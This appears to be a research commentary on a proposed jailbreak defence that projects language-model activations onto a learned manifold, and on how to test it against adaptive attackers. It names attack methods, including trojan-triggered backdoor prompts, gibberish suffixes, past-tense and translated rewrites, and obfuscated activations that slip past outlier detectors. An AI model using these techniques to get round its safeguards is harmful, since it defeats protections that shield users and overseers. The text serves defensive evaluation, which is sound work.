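The abstract names only one attack, backdoored prompting, which usually relies on a trojan trigger. This may be a favourable case for the defence, because such triggers tend to be rare in ordinary text. The abstract does not list the other attacks or specify whether any were adaptive. If none were, the result is comparable to the early figures for PixelDefend and DiffPure, which fell sharply once attackers adapted to those defences.

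The benign target should catch more jailbreaks than a model of all web text would, including some fluent ones. But an attacker can then search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer while keeping the activations close to those of harmless prompts. Obfuscated activations have evaded outlier detectors, which suggests that this is possible.

### What a decisive test would involve

In a convincing evaluation, the attacker would have full knowledge of the projection and search for text prompts that still work after it. The attacks should include gibberish suffixes, fluent rewrites, past-tense requests and translations. If the defence uses random noise, the researchers should repeat the test with the noise fixed and known to the attacker, as others did with DiffPure, to check whether the defence removes the jailbreak or only blocks it by chance. They should also let the attacker change activations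 directly. A defence that withstands this would be very strong, although one that fails might still stop every text prompt.

Tests of these defences would also need a control for disruption, because even random changes to activations can break some jailbreaks, as they did in Ball and colleagues' steering experiments. Comparing projection with a random change of the same size would show how much of the protection comes from moving activations towards the manifold.

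Running the test with two diffusion models, one trained on broad web text and one on harmless prompts only, would show whether jailbreaks push activations off the natural-text manifold or along it. If projection with the web-text model stops most jailbreaks, random changes of the same size do not, and adaptive attackers find no replacements, then jailbreaks would seem to depend on leaving the natural-text region. If attackers instead find working prompts whose activations the projection barely changes, jailbreaks don't need to leave that region.

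If only the manifold model trained on harmless prompts gives protection, the defence is probably working as a filter for harmful topics. Researchers should check whether the language model still refuses plainly worded harmful requests and answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. They should also compare the defence with an ordinary text filter that blocks the same share of legitimate requests, since text filters are much simpler to build and run.
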